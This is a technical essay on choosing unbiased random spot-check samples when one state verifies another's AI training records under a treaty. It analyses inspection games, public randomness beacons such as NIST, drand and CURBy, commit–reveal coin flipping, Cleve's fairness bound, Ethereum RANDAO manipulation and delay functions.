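The two sides have to publish the rule before the challenge exists, down to details that look trivial. If the agreement doesn't say whether numbering starts at zero or one, what order to read the bytes in, or which end to take the blocks from, the rule has eight possible readings, each with its own list of segments. A prover that can argue for whichever reading it prefers gets the best of eight draws, which raises its escape probability to about 31%.

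### Announcing the rate but not the draw

Publishing the rule and the sample size lets the prover calculate exactly how likely it is to get caught, which can help the verifier. For example, suppose a public transport ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. In Avenhaus's model, a passenger who cares only about money buys a ticket if the chance of a check is above 3/60, or 5%, and dodges the fare if it is below that.

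If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, no outcome is stable unless their choices are partly random. When everyone buys a ticket, checks waste money, so the company stops checking, and then nobody buys a ticket. In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers and some passengers still dodge the fare. But if the company can credibly announce a rate just above 5%, every calculating passenger will pay.

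The idea of announcing inspection probabilities in advance goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. His inspector can make such an announcement, but the inspected party cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has promised to obey. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspections. In von Stengel's version, the leader inspects with the same probabilities as an inspector that announces nothing, but does better because the other side stops cheating as long as the inspector has inspections left.

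The prover has to believe such an announcement. Once the prover is honest, the verifier could save money by skipping the checks, and a prover that expects this will start to cheat again. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector decide whether to inspect by spinning a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. For training records, a public draw makes the announcement believable because both sides can see which segments the verifier has to re-run.

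The required rate depends on how much the cheater stands to gain and lose. In Avenhaus's model, a state gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if it is caught, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the escape probability is below b/(b + d). If the escape probability is 4.5%, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 21 times the loss. If the prover can pick the best of ten draws, a gain of 1.7 times the loss is enough.

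A prover that only wants to save computation is easy to deter. Under Zhao and colleagues' conditions, if the reward for training is twice its cost and no other trainer competes for it, checking 16 of 1,000 segments makes honesty the most profitable choice, even without a fine. With a fine as large as the reward, one check is enough. These small numbers do not apply to treaties, because a state that wants a forbidden model has more to gain than the cost of the computation. Announcing the rate can also show a prover that small violations, such as faking a single segment, carry little risk.

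Announcing the rate of checks helps deter a prover from faking segments, because any segment might be checked. If the prover also learns which segments have been drawn, no penalty can deter it, because it can limit its fakes to the other segments and avoid being caught.

Munich's transport authority had a mild form of this problem. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas the model predicts that fines should cover the cost. The inspection rate was about right, but habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check could begin, which Avenhaus gives as one reason for the shortfall.

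## Taking the draw from a public randomness beacon

If the verifier alone produces the challenge that selects the 29 segments, the prover may suspect it of picking segments that contain valuable secrets, but if the prover produces the challenge, the check is worthless. They can instead use a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes signed random values at fixed times. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed such services in 1983, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started running one in 2013. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped prompt the project by pointing out that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines.

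### Naming the round in advance

Anyone can read a beacon's value once it appears, so the two sides have to settle everything else beforehand. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, recommend committing in advance to a written statement. It names the beacon, the exact moment of the draw, the list to sample from and the program that will do the sampling, and it explains what happens if the beacon fails. For the record of 1,000 segments, the procedure could look like this:

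1. The two sides agree to use the value that a certain beacon will publish at noon UTC on 2 March, and fix the program that turns it into 29 segment numbers.
2. The prover delivers its Merkle root by noon on 1 March and gets a signed receipt.
3. At noon on 2 March the beacon publishes its value, and both sides check the signature.
4. Both sides hash the value together with the root and the written statement. The result is the challenge, and the program computes the segments from it.

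Including the root in step 4 gives each record its own draw, even if the verifier checks several records with the same beacon value. The raffle service *Random winners anyone can check* works similarly. It locks and hashes the list of entrants, then uses the first beacon value published at least five minutes later.

The prover may help choose the round, but only before the value exists. If the agreement specifies only "a value from the afternoon of 2 March", the prover can wait and pick a value that suits it. With a beacon that publishes every minute, a single hour gives it 60 values to choose from, which raises its escape probability from 4.5% to about 94%. Choosing among the noon values of seven days raises it to 28%. Kelsey and colleagues therefore recommend noon UTC as the default, and want users who need another time to explain why in advance.

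The day's wait between the deadline and the draw is far longer than any likely error in an official clock. After a power cut at NIST's campus in Boulder, Colorado, in December 2025, the institute's official time was off by about five millionths of a second, which matters to some laboratories but is too small to affect a spot check.

A public ledger's timestamp is weaker evidence of when a commitment was made than a receipt from the verifier. future-drand, an anonymous and unaudited software project from 2026, analyses the case where someone records a commitment on the Ethereum blockchain shortly before a beacon value appears. The operator whose turn it is to add a block can hold back the block containing the commitment, wait for the value, and publish the block only if the result suits it. With a margin of 19 seconds between the commitment and the beacon value, an operator that controls 10%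 of these turns would get such a chance about every 20 minutes, at roughly $480 per attempt. With a margin of 67 seconds, it would have to wait about five months. After about 13 minutes, the block is final and the attack no longer works. But by the project's unverified account, timestamps on another ledger, Robinhood Chain, can lag by up to 96 hours, so even a day's margin would be too short there.

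### The NIST beacon and its operator

NIST's beacon publishes a pulse every minute, containing 512 random bits, a timestamp and a signature. It hashes together the outputs of at least two hardware generators, so one faulty generator does not spoil the result. Each pulse also contains the hash of the previous pulse, so NIST cannot change an old one without being detected. It also includes a pre-commitment, which is the hash of a random value that the beacon will reveal a minute later.

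The service is still a prototype, which NIST labels "Version 2.0 Beta". The reference document by Kelsey and colleagues has been a draft since 2019. NIST planned to finish the document in 2022, but noted in January 2025 that the work was still in progress.

Outsiders can check the signatures, the chain and the pre-commitments, but not whether the numbers were random. Kelsey and colleagues call the operator's unverifiable duties "promises", which include using fresh randomness and not generating values too early. They describe how dishonest software could break both promises by encrypting a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) with a secret key. The results would look random, but anyone with the key could predict them. If the operator also had the signing hardware produce signatures early, it could work out complete pulses in advance and tell the prover which segments to fake.

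As a partial defence against a dishonest operator, the format lets the beacon occasionally mix in an outside value that nobody could have known earlier, such as another beacon's output. If it does this between the prover's deadline and the draw, the operator cannot know the draw early enough to help the prover place its fakes.

The operator could still influence the draw by generating many candidate pulses and releasing the one it likes best. Kelsey and colleagues give the example of hardware that can sign about a million times a minute. An operator that favours the prover needs only about 22 tries on average to find a draw that misses all 100 fakes. With a million tries, an operator that favours the verifier could force any three segments it chose into the sample. This is serious if those segments reveal how the prover trains its models.

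### drand: a value that no single member can compute

drand is software that lets a group of organisations run a beacon together. The group behind the main public network is the League of Entropy, whose founding members include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile.

The members start by generating a signing key that none of them ever holds. The method relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve. Two points determine a straight line, but one point leaves its slope open. If the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, a person who knows one point learns nothing about it, but two people with a point each can work it out. If the threshold, meaning the number of people needed, is t, the members use a polynomial of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine.

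In drand's *Concepts*, which specifies the protocol, the nodes (the members' servers) create the curve together, without a central dealer. Each node picks a random curve and sends every other node one encrypted point on it. It also publishes values that let the recipients check their points, and nodes that send bad points without correcting them drop out. Each remaining node adds up the points it has received. These sums lie on a new curve, which is the sum of the individual curves. No node knows the new curve's secret, because no node has seen all the individual curves.

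The network then produces each random value in four steps:

1. Every node signs the number of the current round with its share of the key and broadcasts this partial signature.
2. Anyone who has collected t valid partial signatures combines them into one complete signature, using a method called BLS after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham.
3. Anyone can check the complete signature with the network's public key.
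4. The hash of the signature is the random value.

For any given message and key, there is only one valid BLS signature. The message is the round number, and the round number follows from the time. Noon UTC on 2 March 2027, for example, is round 37,061,812 of drand's main three-second network. The value for that round is therefore already determined, although nobody should be able to compute it yet. A group of nodes smaller than the threshold cannot predict it because it cannot make the signature. It cannot bias the value either, because any other signature would fail the check. (drand also has an older mode in which each message includes the previous signature, but the values are determined in advance there too.)

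A group that reaches the threshold can compute every value the network will ever produce with that key. drand's *Security Model* acknowledges this and adds that the group could not change those values. That limit does little to protect a spot check, because a prover that knows the draw in advance has no need to change it. The group could also compute the values privately, leaving no trace on the network.

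The members regularly replace their shares with new ones, so an attacker who has stolen fewer than the threshold has to start again. The League of Entropy planned to do this in every quarter of 2026. But the replacement doesn't change the underlying key, so anyone who obtains enough old shares from the same period to meet the threshold can predict all later rounds. Former members who never deleted their shares could do the same if enough of them cooperated.

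It is hard to say exactly how many organisations would have to collude. The League's partner directory has 24 entries, of which eight list the United States, six Switzerland and three China. The others are in Singapore, Germany, South Africa, Portugal, the United Kingdom, Chile and France. But the directory includes organisations that only relay the values, and drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives the number of members as 15. The threshold has to be more than half the nodes, so it would be at least eight with 15 nodes and at least 13 with 24. A state that wants to rely on drand should ask for the current list of nodes and the exact threshold, and check who controls each machine.

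Network failures are less of a problem. If too few nodes are online, drand stops. When enough nodes return, it produces the missing rounds with the same values they would have had. The agreement can therefore require both sides to wait for the named round. NIST's beacon skips a pulse that is more than 15 seconds late, so users need a substitute. An attacker who knocks out almost half of drand's nodes can make its own node the last one needed to produce a value. The attacker then sees the value before everyone else and can delay it, but the prover has committed by then. In February 2026 the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed no downtime in the previous 90 days.

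A large quantum computer would be more dangerous. It could use Shor's algorithm to calculate drand's private key from its public key, and so reveal all future rounds. Completed checks would still be safe, because the draw only has to stay secret until the prover has committed. The two sides could therefore use drand for now and switch to another source later, provided each side learned of such a machine before its rival used it. NIST's random values come from hardware, so a quantum computer could not predict them even if it forged NIST's signatures.

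Ordinary computers can also become powerful enough to break a cryptographic system. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports a warning that today's machines can attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. drand runs several networks of different strength. According to future-drand, one of them, evmnet, has about 80 bits of security, meaning an attack would take about 2^80 steps, while the main network has 120 bits or more. An agreement should name the stronger network by its public key.

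### CURBy and what its certificate proves

CURBy, the University of Colorado's beacon, uses quantum physics to show that nobody could have known its raw data in advance. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes an experiment, called a Bell test, on NIST's Boulder campus. A laser produces pairs of entangled photons, and optical fibres carry the photons in each pair to separate stations 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, each station randomly chooses one of two angles at which to measure its photon. It records the result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice.

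Quantum mechanics predicts that the two stations' results will be more strongly correlated than any plan made in advance could achieve. If the experiment finds such correlations, and no signal travels faster than light, then the results did not exist beforehand for anyone to copy.

The experiment makes 15 million such measurements in a minute. Most record no photon at all, so the university's computers condense the data into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. This calculation needs a second random input, which comes from drand. The order of the steps is important:

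1. The university publishes the statistical test that it will apply.
2. NIST runs the experiment and publishes a hash of the data.
3. The university applies the test and either reports a failure or commits to using the next drand value.
4. drand publishes that value, and the university calculates the result.

Each party records its steps in its own hash chain, and the chains include one another's hashes, so a party would have to rewrite the others' chains as well to change its history unnoticed. In the first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Most of the failures came from software errors in the devices that record when photons arrive. A pulse usually took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. The detectors must be recooled every day, which leaves about 17 hours of operation, and one hardware failure stopped the experiment for about 40 hours.

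The certificate guarantees that the probability of success multiplied by the output's deviation from perfect uniformity is at most 2^-64, which is extremely small. The guarantee holds only if Kavuri and colleagues are right to trust the devices that record arrival times, the generators that choose the angles, and the measured distances between the stations, some of which they took with a tape measure.

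A rival state cannot check any of this from the downloaded data, because a computer that knows both stations' settings can invent results with the right correlations, using a secret key to make them look random. NIST itself describes the assurance from Bell tests as internal, meaning it is for the people who operate the experiment. To get that assurance themselves, Chinese experts would have to inspect the equipment on a US government campus and make sure nobody changed it afterwards.

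Forging the data would not let the forger control the output, though, because the drand value appears only after the data and the method are fixed. The university also cannot see that value and then claim that a test failed, because it has to report any failure in step 3. So neither Boulder nor colluding drand members can determine the result alone, because it depends on both the drand value and the photon measurements.

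### Combining beacons

Two states can also combine beacons that they do not fully trust. It isn't enough to hash the values together, because a dishonest beacon could wait for the other's value and then choose its own to get the draw it wants. The pre-commitments in NIST's format prevent this. Suppose the United States and China each ran a beacon in that format. The procedure by Kelsey and colleagues would work as follows:

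1. At noon, each beacon publishes a pulse with the hash of the random value that it will reveal at 12:01. Both sides save the two pulses within 45 seconds, before either value can appear.
2. At 12:01, the beacons reveal the values, and both sides check them against the hashes.
3. Both sides hash the two noon outputs, the two revealed values and the written statement together to get the challenge.

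If the American beacon is honest, the Chinese one has to commit before it can know the American value, and vice versa, so one honest beacon is enough to make the challenge unpredictable. The format is public, and Kelsey and colleagues mention compatible projects in Chile and Brazil, so a third country could also contribute a value.

A dishonest beacon operator can still withhold its value. At 12:01 it can wait for the other beacon's value, calculate the draw, and claim a technical fault if it dislikes the result. Under the procedure, users then abandon the attempt. If they try again, a prover whose government runs the withholding beacon gets the better of two draws, which roughly doubles its chance of escape. Drawing without the missing value doesn't help, because the operator can still choose between the draw with its value and the draw without it. Any joint draw has this problem if one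 party can see the other contributions before releasing its own.

Putting drand last would remove most of the advantage. Suppose the two national beacons reveal their values at 12:01, and the challenge also includes drand's value for 12:05. A national beacon's operator deciding at 12:01 whether to withhold its value does not yet know the draw, so it has no reason to prefer a new one. This protection fails if the operator's government also has enough drand shares to compute the 12:05 value early. drand's members can delay their value but cannot change it.

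### Block hashes, share prices and dice

A beacon needs an operator, so several researchers have looked for sources of randomness that already exist. Kelsey and colleagues list proposals based on cryptocurrencies, financial data, lotteries and atmospheric noise.

Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, which takes the draw from the next block on a ledger, belongs to this group. On the Bitcoin ledger, computers called miners compete to find a block with an unusually small hash. Nobody can predict the winning hash, but the miner who finds it sees it before anyone else. If it leads to an unwelcome draw, the miner can discard the block and keep searching, though someone else may find the next one. A miner with a third of the network's computing power who wants to help the prover can raise the escape probability from 4.5% to about 6.6%.

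A state could go further and pay other miners to discard their blocks. If all of them cooperated, it would have to discard about 21 blocks on average before finding a favourable one. Each block is worth 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees, so the total cost would be about 66 bitcoins plus fees. That cost is high enough to protect a raffle, but it is small for a government that wants to hide a forbidden training run.

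The prover could bias a draw based on share prices without moving the market much, even though thousands of traders influence those prices. The draw depends on a hash of the prices, and changing any price by one cent produces a completely new hash. If the prover can place the last orders in three thinly traded shares, and leave each closing price unchanged or move it a cent up or down, it can choose among 27 hashes, which gives it an escape probability of about 71%. The exchange that publishes the prices can also see them first. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on how to treat later corrections to the prices.

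Election officials use a simpler method. In Colorado, counties submit their ballot records before an audit, and then people at a public meeting roll ten-sided dice to create a 20-digit number. A published program uses this number to select the ballots to check. Anyone can attend the meeting and repeat the calculation.

Dice suit the example record even better, because three ten-sided dice, read as the digits of a number, give exactly the segment numbers from 000 to 999. The two delegations could draw 29 segments without a computer by throwing the dice 29 times, plus once more for each repeat.

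It is difficult to make sure the dice are fair. If the prover supplies a die for the first digit that never lands on 4, nobody will check segments 400 to 499, and the prover can put all 100 fakes there. To prevent this, each delegation could throw its own dice under a cup. They would lift the cups together, add the matching digits, and keep only the last digit of each sum. If one side's dice are fair and neither side can see the other's throw in advance, every segment is equally likely to be drawn. People who were not in the room would have to rely on witnesses or a video, whereas anyone can check a beacon's signature years later.

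### What the United States and China could accept

Neither government would have good reason to rely on the other's national beacon alone, though how serious the objection is depends on who is being inspected. If the United States is the prover, it could cheat because NIST can know the values early, so China could not accept the NIST beacon. If China is the prover, NIST's early knowledge would not help China cheat, but the United States could steer the sample towards segments it wanted to study. The same applies in reverse to a Chinese state beacon.

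NIST's history would not help to persuade China. The institute once standardised a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designer could predict its output. Less seriously, it published a set of elliptic curves in 2000 without explaining the random-looking seeds behind them. The explanation was innocent but took 26 years to find. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that researchers traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number function started from the computer's clock.

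CURBy has better evidence for its randomness, but the experiment is on an American government site. China would have little reason to prefer it to drand unless it could inspect the equipment. The United States could trust the output for its own purposes but would still have to convince China.

drand is the strongest existing candidate for both. Its software is open, and the League's steward is a Swiss association, according to the Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*. The United States has the least to fear from the current membership, since the three Chinese entries in the directory are far too few to reach a threshold. China has more reason to hesitate. If every entry in the directory stood for one node, the American and Swiss ones together would number 14, one more than a threshold of 13. Nothing suggests that these organisations would collude, but an intelligence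 service might break into their servers instead.

The two states could run the same software with members chosen for the purpose. Suppose each state nominates five nodes, neutral countries provide another five, and the threshold is 11. Even if all the neutral countries helped one state, that state would have only ten shares and could not predict the draw. But either state could stop the network by switching off its own five nodes, since only ten would remain.

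No threshold avoids this. If the network can continue without China's nodes, the others can also compute its values without China, and the same is true for the United States. For a treaty, the power to stop the network is the lesser danger, because everyone can see that a value is missing and whose nodes have stopped, whereas secret prediction may never be discovered. The agreement would have to keep the named round in force until the network resumes, so that a state that switches off its nodes can delay the draw but cannot get a new one.

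## Drawing jointly and the advantage of revealing last

Two states that accept no outside beacon can still draw the segments together, with each supplying part of the random number. They can do this by throwing dice under cups, but only if both delegations are in one room. Cryptographers have studied how to do this remotely since about 1980, but they have never fully solved the problem that one side learns the result first and can refuse to finish.

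### Flipping a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then reports tails, he has no reason to believe her. Blum's solution is for Alice to commit to a secret number before Bob guesses something about it:

1. Bob multiplies two large secret primes of a certain kind and sends Alice the product, n.
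2. Alice picks a secret number x, divides x² by n, and sends Bob the remainder.
3. Bob guesses which of two groups x belongs to.
4. Alice reveals x, and Bob checks it against the remainder. The coin is heads if he guessed right.

In a toy example, the product is 77, which is 7 × 11. If Alice picks 10, she sends 23, the remainder when 10² = 100 is divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 67, 32 and 45. A quick calculation separates 10 and 67 from 32 and 45, but Bob can't tell which pair includes Alice's number, because all four give 23.

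If Bob guesses right, Alice would like to claim that she picked 32. But anyone who knows a number from each group can find the primes (32 − 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77), so finding a substitute is as hard as factoring n. Blum's primes had 80 digits each, which made factoring n infeasible in 1981.

### Commit–reveal

With a hash function, both states can contribute in the same way. The usual method is called commit–reveal:

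1. After the prover has handed over its Merkle root, each state secretly picks a random 256-bit number.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its number together with its own name.
3. When both hashes have arrived, the states reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They compare the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the challenge.

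The name in step 2 prevents copying. Without it, the prover could send back the verifier's hash, wait for the verifier to reveal its number, and repeat that number. Two identical numbers give a challenge of all zeros, so the prover would know the draw before writing its record.

As with the combined beacons, one honest contributor is enough to make the challenge uniform, provided both reveal. Suppose the verifier picks its bits fairly and the prover doesn't. Each of the verifier's bits is equally likely to keep or flip the prover's bit, so each resulting bit is 0 half the time, whatever number the prover committed to.

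The weakness is also the same, because the two states cannot reveal their numbers at the same instant. If the prover waits for the verifier's number, it can work out the draw before it replies, and claim a computer failure if the draw includes a faked segment. If the two sides then start again, the prover's chance of escaping detection rises from 4.5% to about 9%. Three such excuses raise it to about 17%.

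Drawing the segments one at a time would make this worse. The prover could save its excuse for the first faked segment that came up, have only that segment replaced, and keep the honest ones already drawn. A single excuse would raise its chance of escaping detection to about 18%, so the two sides should draw the whole sample with one challenge.

Blum foresaw that a party might stop partway if it disliked the result. In his scheme, Alice and Bob sign their messages so that either can take the other to court, where a judge orders the loser to finish, but rival states have no such judge.

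### What Cleve proved

No cleverer exchange of messages can remove this advantage completely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit. If the two bits always agree when both parties are honest, at least one party can push the other's bit away from 50–50 by at least 1/(8r + 2), simply by stopping at the right moment. That is at least 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with a hundred. (More generally, if the bits agree with probability ½ + ε, the bias is at least ε/(4r + 1).)

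The result also applies to challenges, because two states that could draw a perfectly fair 256-bit number could use its first bit as a perfectly fair coin.

Cleve's proof covers every kind of cryptography, and the cheater needs hardly more computing power than an honest party. But it does rest on three assumptions:

- The two parties have no trusted third party to help them.
- An honest party has to settle on a result even if the other one stops.
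- The cheater has time, before sending its next message, to work out what result it would get if the other party stopped.

The proof tracks each party's fallback, which is what it would output if the other party went silent at that moment. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. (If one party's fallback is biased, the other party can bias the result by stopping immediately.) At the end they always match, so at least one of the 2r messages in between must raise the chance of a match by 1/(4r) or more.

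Around that message, one party's fallback already reflects new information about the final result and the other's does not. If the better-informed party likes what it learns, it continues and lets the other catch up. Otherwise it quits and leaves the other with an outdated fallback. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple quitting strategies like this and shows that their average bias reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it. In commit–reveal, the whole jump happens at the last message, which is why the last revealer has so much power.

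More rounds can shrink the advantage. Cleve describes a draw in which the parties flip r coins in turn and take the majority. The party that sees each coin first can stop to avoid one it dislikes, but the other party then flips the remaining coins alone. With 101 coins, a single coin decides the majority only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. The bias of this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev later gave a method whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, the fastest rate Cleve's bound allows.

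These methods produce a fair coin, but a cheating prover faces a very uneven one, with a 4.5% chance of escape. Uneven coins don't seem to remove the advantage of revealing last, because *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (2019) extends a related limit, for cheaters with unlimited computing power, to coins of any weighting.

Another approach is to avoid the third assumption by making the draw's outcome slow to compute. Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues prove in *Good things come to those who wait* that any draw that gets around Cleve's result by limiting the cheater's time must contain such a slow computation, called a delay function.

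For an inspection, though, it may be enough that a party able to bias the draw cannot benefit from doing so. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, point out that Blum had a weaker requirement than Cleve, since he wanted only to stop a cheater from biasing the coin in its own favour and did not mind if it could bias the coin against itself. Two parties can achieve this with standard cryptography and a rule that a party who quits partway loses the toss.

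### Withholding on Ethereum

Since 2020, the Ethereum blockchain has run a draw in which one participant reveals last. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots of 12 seconds each, and assigns a participant to add a block in each slot. A participant's chance of getting a slot is proportional to its stake, the money it has deposited.

The assignments come from a running random value called RANDAO. A participant that adds a block also signs the epoch number, and the software mixes a hash of that signature into the running value. Only one signature is valid, so the participant can't choose its contribution, only withhold it by skipping the block. The value at the end of an epoch determines who gets the slots two epochs later.

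A participant with the last slot of an epoch can therefore choose between two values, one with its signature and one without. With the last two slots it can choose among four values, and with the last k slots among 2^k. Skipping an earlier block is pointless if an honest participant adds one afterwards, because that participant's signature scrambles the value again.

A participant loses the reward for each block it skips. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the best way to balance these losses against gaining extra slots later. They found that a participant with 5% of the stake can get 5.05% of the blocks, one with 20% can get 20.68%, and one with 45% can get 48.49%. The gain is small because a participant with a modest stake seldom holds the last slots.

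Nobody seems to be manipulating the draw on a large scale. Alpturer and Weinberg looked at about 18 months of blocks, in which participants missed 0.95% of their slots on average, and found no significant rise in missed slots at the ends of epochs. They leave open whether someone could manipulate the draw profitably without changing this pattern.

That analysis counted every block as equally valuable. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) accounts for other rewards, including the money participants make by choosing and ordering a block's transactions. In one model, 40% of the reward for a skipped block passes to the next block, so a manipulator that also holds the next slot loses less by skipping. Another adds a large bonus for five or more blocks in a row, which might allow someone to manipulate a price that other contracts rely on.

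| Stake | Gain if all blocks pay the same | Gain if 40% passes to the next block | Gain with a bonus for long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | about 5% | about 10% |

The gains are relative to what the same participant would earn honestly. Alpturer and colleagues describe the bonus as an illustration, because there is little sign that participants exploit long runs today.

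They also tested a fine for skipping any of the last eight slots. The fine is eight times as high for the last slot as for the eighth from last, and it rises further if the participant skips several. Missing the last two slots costs about twice as much as missing only the last. They calculated how large the fine must be to make manipulation not worthwhile for stakes of 5% to 10%. Small operators miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, but most of these misses fall earlier in the epoch and would not be fined.

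RANDAO may be unsafe for inspections even though these gains are small. If two states took their challenge from the value at the end of an epoch named in advance, a prover with 20% of the stake would raise its escape probability from 4.5% to about 5.8%. The lost rewards would not deter a government hiding a forbidden model. A draw between only two states is much worse, because a prover allowed to reveal second always has the last slot.

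In *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, Bonneau (2025) names two general drawbacks of such fines. The system has to punish harmless failures as well as deliberate ones, and nobody can reliably estimate the most an attacker might gain if people use the same draw for several purposes. Both drawbacks apply to states. Observers can also look for suspicious patterns across thousands of Ethereum epochs, whereas a treaty with one draw a month would give them only twelve draws a year.

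### When the prover says its line is down

Suppose the verifier has revealed its number, and the prover goes silent and later blames a power cut. The verifier can't tell whether this is true, so the agreement needs a rule for what happens next. The table compares four such rules, assuming a cheating prover uses the excuse once.

| Response to silence | Escape probability of a cheat | Cost to an honest prover |
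| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw again | 9% | None |
| Use zero in place of the missing number | 9% | None |
| Draw again with 58 segments instead of 29 | 4.7% | 29 more segments to open |
| Count silence as a violation | 4.5% | A false accusation |

Replacing the missing number with a default value still lets the prover choose between two draws, as with a missing beacon value, even though it sounds stricter than drawing again.

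Doubling the sample removes almost all of the advantage without accusing anyone. A cheating prover that goes silent then has to pass 58 checks, and it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. But the verifier now gains from the prover's outages, so if it wants to see more of the prover's training methods, it has a reason to cause an outage by cutting the cable.

Counting silence as a violation is the closest equivalent to Blum's judge, but silence alone doesn't prove cheating. Suppose an honest prover loses its number in 1% of draws, while a cheating one goes silent whenever the draw includes a fake, about 95% of the time. If the verifier initially thought there was a 1% chance of cheating, one silence should raise that to about 49%. That is enough to justify an investigation, though it is weak grounds for declaring that a rival has broken a treaty.

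As with drand, the parties should wait out an outage rather than draw again. The prover's number and record are already fixed, so the number still produces the same 29 segments if it arrives three days late.

The number is also only 32 bytes long. The prover can keep copies in several buildings and, if the network fails, read the number out over the telephone or have its embassy deliver it on paper. If the agreement allows a week and several ways to deliver the number, an honest prover should almost never miss the deadline, and the verifier would find it hard to block them all. Treating silence as a violation is much more reasonable after a week than after an hour.

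### Sharing the secret with others

Another remedy is to make a missing number recoverable, using shares and a threshold as drand does for its key. Before the reveal, each participant gives every other one a share of its number, so that enough of them together can rebuild the number if its owner does not reveal it. Bonneau and colleagues trace the idea to 1985.

If it takes t shares out of n to rebuild a number, t dishonest participants can learn the honest ones' numbers early and adapt their own, while n − t + 1 can block the recovery. Raising t therefore makes the first attack harder and the second easier. The scheme can withstand both only if most participants are honest. Cleve likewise extended his proof to larger groups and found that half the members are enough to bias the result.

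Do, Tran and Le (2024) propose this method for Ethereum in *RANDAO-based RNG*. They point out that dishonest share-holders who reach the threshold no longer need the last slots of an epoch to manipulate the draw.

Secret sharing doesn't help two states on their own, because the verifier would be the only holder of the prover's shares. If the verifier could rebuild the prover's number from them, it would know that number from the start and could choose its own to get any draw it liked. If it couldn't rebuild the number, the prover could still withhold it. The method only works if the states admit neutral participants, which would raise much the same questions about membership and thresholds as drand does.

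### Making the prover reveal first

The simplest remedy is to give the last move to the party with less to gain from it. The verifier does not know which segments are fake, so it can't use a veto to help the prover escape. In Blum's terms, the verifier should play Alice:

1. The prover hands over its Merkle root.
2. The verifier picks a secret random number and sends its hash.
3. The prover sends its own random number openly. It needs no hash because it doesn't know the verifier's number.
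4. The verifier reveals its number, and both sides calculate the challenge.

A prover that goes silent at step 3 does not yet know the draw, so it has no reason to prefer another one. Its escape probability stays at 4.5% even if the agreement excuses every outage.

The verifier can still refuse to reveal at step 4, perhaps because the draw left out a segment that it wanted to study for other reasons. Any particular segment has a 2.9% chance of being in the sample, and one veto raises this to 5.7%. If the verifier wants three particular segments, a single draw includes all of them about once in 45,000 tries, and a veto raises this to about once in 23,000. A prover worried about its secrets could probably accept these odds.

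The agreement can deter even this by cancelling the inspection if the verifier never reveals its number. A verifier that stays silent then loses its chance to catch a cheat, just as Alice would lose the car. The verifier should have the same week and the same choice of routes before the inspection is cancelled, since its lines can fail too.

With two states, a random reveal order would be worse than a fixed one, because the prover would be last half the time and its average escape probability would be about 6.7%. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses a random order to make it hard for an attacker in a large group to arrange to be last. Each participant hashes its secret twice. The participants first reveal the inner hashes, which together determine the order in which they reveal the secrets. Lee and Gee leave formal security proofs to future work.

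Allies should not each contribute a number. Chung and colleagues prove that once at least two parties want each outcome, no draw can stop every coalition from gaining by cheating. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, have since designed draws that withstand some coalitions of more than half the parties, but having each side agree on a single number is easier.

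If the two states inspect each other, they need a separate draw for each training record. If they used one draw for both, each state would be a prover in it, and whichever revealed last could veto a result that exposed its own fakes. With separate draws, the state under inspection reveals first and its inspector reveals last.

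## Delay functions as a remedy for the last revealer

The last revealer can exploit its position only if it can work out the draw before its time runs out. A delay function prevents this by making the final step of the draw slow. For example, the two states combine their random numbers and feed the result into a calculation that takes two hours. If the window for contributions closes after ten minutes, nobody knows the draw in time to withhold a number or pick a better one. Cleve's theorem does not rule out this remedy, because it assumes a cheater can compute the result in time.

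Each step of a delay function must depend on the one before, so that a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. A verifiable delay function (VDF) also lets other people check the result quickly, and has only one valid result for each input.

### Repeated squaring

The best-known VDFs square a number again and again. They need a modulus N, which is the product of two large secret primes. Starting from an input x, a computer squares x, divides by N, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on, T times in all. The result is

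y = x^(2^T) mod N

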